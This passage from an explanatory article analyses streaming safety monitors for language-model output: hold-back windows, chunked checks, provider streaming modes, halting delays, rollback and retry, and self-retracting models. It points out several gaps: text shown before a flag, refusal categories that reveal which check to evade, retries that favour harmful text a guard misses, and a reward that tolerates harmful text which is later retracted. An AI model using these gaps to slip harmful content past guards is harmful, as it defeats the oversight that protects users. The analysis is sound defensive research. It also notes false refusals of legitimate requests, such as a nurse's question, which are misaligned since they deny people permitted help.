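Monitors that edit are also harder to combine than monitors that halt. If one adds a helpline number at the end of an answer and another removes phone numbers, the second will delete the helpline number.

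A monitor can't suppress every action. It can't hold back an email until it has seen the reply, for example, because the reply comes only if the email is sent. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds this limit into the theory by separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. A monitor can control a token until the service displays it, and can only observe it after that.

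### The price of a hold-back window

A hold-back window keeps the latest tokens hidden until the monitor has checked them. If a model produces 50 tokens per second, a 100-token window delays the first visible word by two seconds. Text then appears at the usual speed, and the last 100 tokens can appear together as soon as the final check is done. A 300-token answer is therefore complete after about six seconds, with or without the window.

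Suppose the monitor raises its alarm at token 120 of the turning answer, after 30 tokens of instructions. With a window of 100 tokens, the user has seen only the first 20, all harmless. With a window of 20, the user has seen 100 tokens, including the first ten of the instructions.

The window has to cover every source of delay. If the monitor needs d tokens of harmful text before it reacts, checks once every c tokens, and takes ℓ seconds to deliver a verdict and act on it while the model produces g tokens per second, then no harmful text appears as long as the window w satisfies

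$$w\ \ge\ d+c+g\,\ell$$

With d = 25, c = 20, g = 50 and ℓ = 0.2, the window must hold 55 tokens, which holds the text back by 1.1 seconds. Because d varies from answer to answer, a window sized for the median d would be too short for up to half of the harmful answers that the monitor catches.

A service can make the delay much less noticeable by showing text more slowly than the model writes it. Suppose it starts after ten tokens, or 0.2 seconds, and then displays ten tokens per second, about twice the speed at which people read. When the model finishes a 300-token answer at six seconds, the screen shows 58 tokens. The monitor can then judge the complete answer before the user sees the other 242. In the turning answer, the first word of the instructions would appear more than three seconds after the model had finished. Slowing the display doesn't help with answers that are harmful from the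 start, which make up most of the test sets, and it would annoy people who skim and delay programs that need the text quickly.

### Checking in chunks

The commercial services whose documentation describes their streaming modes check pieces larger than a single token.

NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* describes NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to chatbots, and recommends checking output in chunks of 200 to 256 tokens when a check needs context, such as detecting made-up facts, and 128 tokens for a faster response. Each check also includes some of the preceding text, 50 tokens by default. With chunks of 200, a 300-token answer takes two checks, which process 350 tokens in all. If the service holds back each chunk until its check finishes, the user waits at least four seconds for the first word. The second check starts at token 151, so it can miss a violation that depends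 on an earlier sentence.

At the other extreme, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets a default interval of 50 characters for agents on Amazon's cloud service. That is about 12 tokens, so a 300-token answer takes about 24 checks. Customers can choose a longer interval to run fewer checks.

A chunk gives less protection than a sliding window of the same size, because the service releases the end of a chunk before the model has written anything after it. If a chunk of the bleach answer ended after the first sentence, the guard would check the myth without the correction. A sliding window of 100 tokens keeps every token hidden until the model has written 100 more or finished the answer.

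All three providers also offer a faster mode that shows text before checking it. NVIDIA's "stream_first" setting sends tokens to the user while the toolkit collects them for checking. If a check fails, the toolkit sends an error message, and the developer's application has to handle any text already on the screen.

Microsoft's *Content streaming*, which covers OpenAI models on the Azure cloud, promises a signal within about 1,000 characters of the text that broke the policy, or about 250 tokens and five seconds of generation. In the turning answer, the instructions start around character 360 of 1,200, so the signal could arrive within that limit but after the user had seen all of them. Microsoft suggests the faster mode for uses such as internal programming tools and creative writing, and the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

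In the faster mode, Azure also reports how much of the text it has checked. An application could display only the checked text, but that would reintroduce the hold-back window that the faster mode was meant to avoid.

Amazon's faster mode can truncate a response by blocking later chunks once a check fails, but AWS warns that it doesn't support masking, which replaces sensitive details such as names with a placeholder. Masking edits text, and the service can edit only text it hasn't yet sent.

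### From verdict to effect

A monitor's verdict, even if correct, prevents nothing until the output stops. Schneider lists as an assumption of the theory that the monitor has enough control over the program to keep it from taking further steps. Some safety properties are unenforceable because no monitor has that control. For example, no monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource, because stopping the program doesn't stop time from passing.

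The error in Anthropic's 2025 tests let up to 128 tokens through after a flag. At 50 tokens per second, that is only 2.6 seconds of output, but it is nearly 100 words, enough for several steps of a procedure. Such a delay can also make a service's performance differ from its classifier's measured performance. Sharma and colleagues' estimate of how often harmful text appears before a flag assumes that output stops at exactly the flagged token. A service that stops later will do worse unless a hold-back window makes up the difference.

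Halting a large job takes longer. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In that time, a single stream at 50 tokens per second produces 1,750 tokens, nearly six answers of the length used here. This control is for long-running jobs and would be far too slow to protect the reader of one answer.

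Human review adds much more time. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a system in which classifiers pass suspicious activity to an automated investigator that can page staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff can't clear the flag in that time. An agent can take many actions in half an hour, so such a system can end a run that is going wrong slowly but acts too late to prevent a single irreversible tool call.

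### What a stopped user or program receives

When Anthropic's streaming classifiers stop a response, the developer's program receives the text generated so far, the stop reason "refusal", and a category with a short explanation. In the documentation's example, the category is "cyber" and the explanation is that the request could enable cyber harm. The category helps an honest user see what went wrong, but an attacker can also use it, along with the point where the text breaks off, to work out which kind of check to get around.

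A program can easily miss such a stop and may then present a partial answer as complete. The refusal has the same success status code as a complete answer, so a developer who checks only for errors won't notice it. In batch jobs, a refused request counts as a success. In Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn can carry the ordinary stop reason for a finished turn, so the program has to check a separate field to tell the two apart.

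The developer must also remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals continue. Someone halfway through a long piece of work can therefore lose more than one answer to a false alarm.

Anthropic recommends sending the refused request to another Claude model, since the same model will usually refuse again. For most models, Anthropic's servers can do this automatically. Developers who build their own retry get a credit so that they don't pay part of the prompt's cost twice. In the theory's terms, this replaces a cut with an insertion. A mistaken stop then does less harm, because a nurse who asks about overdoses may still get an answer. But a malicious request also gets a second chance, so the second model needs its own monitor.

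Other services charge customers part of the cost of a stopped answer. On Azure, Microsoft charges for the prompt and for all the tokens generated before the filter stopped the answer.

### Withdrawing text already shown

If harmful text is already on the screen, the application can still delete it. DeepSeek's chatbot deleted its account of the Tiananmen Square massacre in this way, and Microsoft advises developers who use the faster mode to build in a way to delete displayed text. Such deletion is a form of what *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) calls adaptation, which may let a violation happen and then limits its effects, whereas enforcement prevents the violation.

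How much withdrawing text achieves depends on who is reading. Suppose the service shows the answer that turns harmful as the model writes it, and deletes the instructions when an alarm goes off at token 120, after 2.4 seconds. Someone who reads five tokens per second has read 12 tokens by then. Even if the deletion came five seconds later, that person would have read only 37 tokens and would not have reached the instructions at token 91. But a user who wants the instructions can scroll ahead or record the screen, and a program that receives the stream keeps every token. Withdrawal can therefore protect a child from a disturbing passage, but it does little to stop someone who is deliberately seeking such text.

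Deleting only the harmful part also requires knowing where it is. Azure marks the position of flagged text only coarsely. In Microsoft's example, a request for song lyrics, the flagged stretch runs from character 65 to character 1,056.

### Rolling back and trying again

After an alarm, a service with a hold-back window can discard the hidden text and let the model continue differently from an earlier point, instead of ending the answer. In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built such a system around a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It hides the latest 40 tokens, and a guard checks the text after every 20 new ones. If the guard finds the text unsafe, the system deletes the 40 hidden tokens and generates 40 others, up to five times.

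The simplest version samples again. The full method, called introspection, makes the model criticize itself. The system tells the model to reflect on its mistake and to begin with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This criticism fills the window and becomes part of the answer. A separate classifier judged the finished answers, and GPT-4o compared their quality with that of its own answers to the same prompts.

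| What fills the window after a rollback | Harmful answers | Quality (share of comparisons won) | Average wait, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh sample | 10.1% | 58.3% | 66 |
| The apologetic opening, then a fresh sample | 6.1% | 55.2% | 54 |
| A self-criticism without the set opening | 5.8% | 54.7% | 58 |
| A self-criticism with the set opening | 4.5% | 56.0% | 57 |

In a pilot study, the same model gave harmful answers 12.3% of the time with no intervention, so sampling again achieved little. The rollback may have been too short, as the turning answer illustrates. If the guard raises the alarm at token 110 and the system rolls back 40 tokens, the model resumes at token 70, after it has written "if you have already made up your mind". At that point V, the probability of eventual harm, is still about 0.85. A rollback of 50 tokens would reach token 60, before that clause begins, where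 V is 0.10.

Retrying also selects for harmful text that the guard can't recognize. Suppose the guard misses 10% of harmful continuations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, independently on each attempt. From a point where V = 0.85, a service that cuts the answer at the first alarm lets harm through in 0.85 × 0.1, or 8.5%, of cases. If it retries until the guard is satisfied, the share rises to

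$$\frac{0.85\times0.1}{0.85\times0.1+0.15\times0.95}\approx 37\%$$

From a point where V = 0.10, the same calculation gives about 1%. Retrying is therefore much safer when the rollback goes back far enough.

In experiments by Hu and colleagues, enlarging the window reduced harmful answers more than adding retries did. With a 20-token window, the share of harmful answers leveled off at around 4.5% as retries increased. With a larger window and only one retry, it fell to about 1%, with an average wait of 120 tokens, or 2.4 seconds at 50 tokens per second. These tests used introspection, so some of the gain may come from the longer self-criticism that fits into a larger window.

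Intervening only after an alarm preserves much more of the text's quality than intervening all the time. One method the researchers tested, contrastive decoding, lowers the probability of words that an uncensored model favors. At full strength on every token, it reduced harmful answers to 6.6% but also reduced the quality score to nearly zero. When the system used it only after a rollback, 4.6% of answers were harmful and the quality score was 49.6%.

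When a harmless request sets off the guard, introspection still gives the model an instruction that describes the request as harmful. A nurse who asks a legitimate question may therefore get an apology for a good answer.

### Models that take back their own words

A model can also learn to roll back its answer without a separate guard. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to produce a special reset token when their answer has become unsafe. The service discards the answer up to that token, and the model starts over. The discarded text stays in the model's context, where it can help the model recognize what to avoid.

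On 1,033 dangerous prompts, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time with the reset token, compared with 5.2% for a model that had the same training but no reset token. For the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the rates were 6.1% and 10.8%. Scores for general helpfulness rose slightly for Llama and fell slightly for Gemma. The Llama model reset itself on half of the dangerous prompts, although the model without the token gave unsafe answers to only one in 20, so many of the resets were probably unnecessary. On ordinary prompts the models almost never reset.

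The resets delayed the first useful token by about a second on the dangerous prompts and lowered the useful output per second by 12%. Slightly lowering the probability of the reset token removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. But Zhang and colleagues measured the time until the first token that stays in the answer, and nobody knows which tokens will stay until the answer ends. A streaming service would therefore have to hold text back or remove it from the screen.

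Starting over also discards good text when only one sentence of a long answer is at fault. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose how many of their most recent tokens to retract. A small buffer in the service removes those tokens before the user sees them, and the model continues from there. The researchers first trained the model on good answers with harmful passages inserted, so they knew exactly what it should retract. Then the model wrote its own answers and a second language model judged them.

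The success rate of attacks fell from 24–28% to 1–2% on harmful requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and from 68–81% to 3–7% when attackers planted harmful text in the middle of an answer. Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by no more than half a point, but these tests don't measure whether the model also retracts harmless text on sensitive subjects.

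Most of the protection came from retracting harmful text, not from writing less of it. For one model, attacks on the harmful requests succeeded 24% of the time before the training and 1% after it. Blocking the retraction tokens in the trained model raised the rate to 18%.

The reward may help explain this. The model earns +1 for an answer that is harmless throughout, and also for one that it corrects successfully. It gets −1 for a harmful answer without a retraction, −0.5 for an unnecessary retraction and −0.2 for a failed correction. The model therefore loses no reward by writing something harmful as long as it corrects it successfully, and the user's protection depends on the size of the buffer. If the model retracts 60 tokens and the buffer holds 40, the first 20 have already appeared on the screen.
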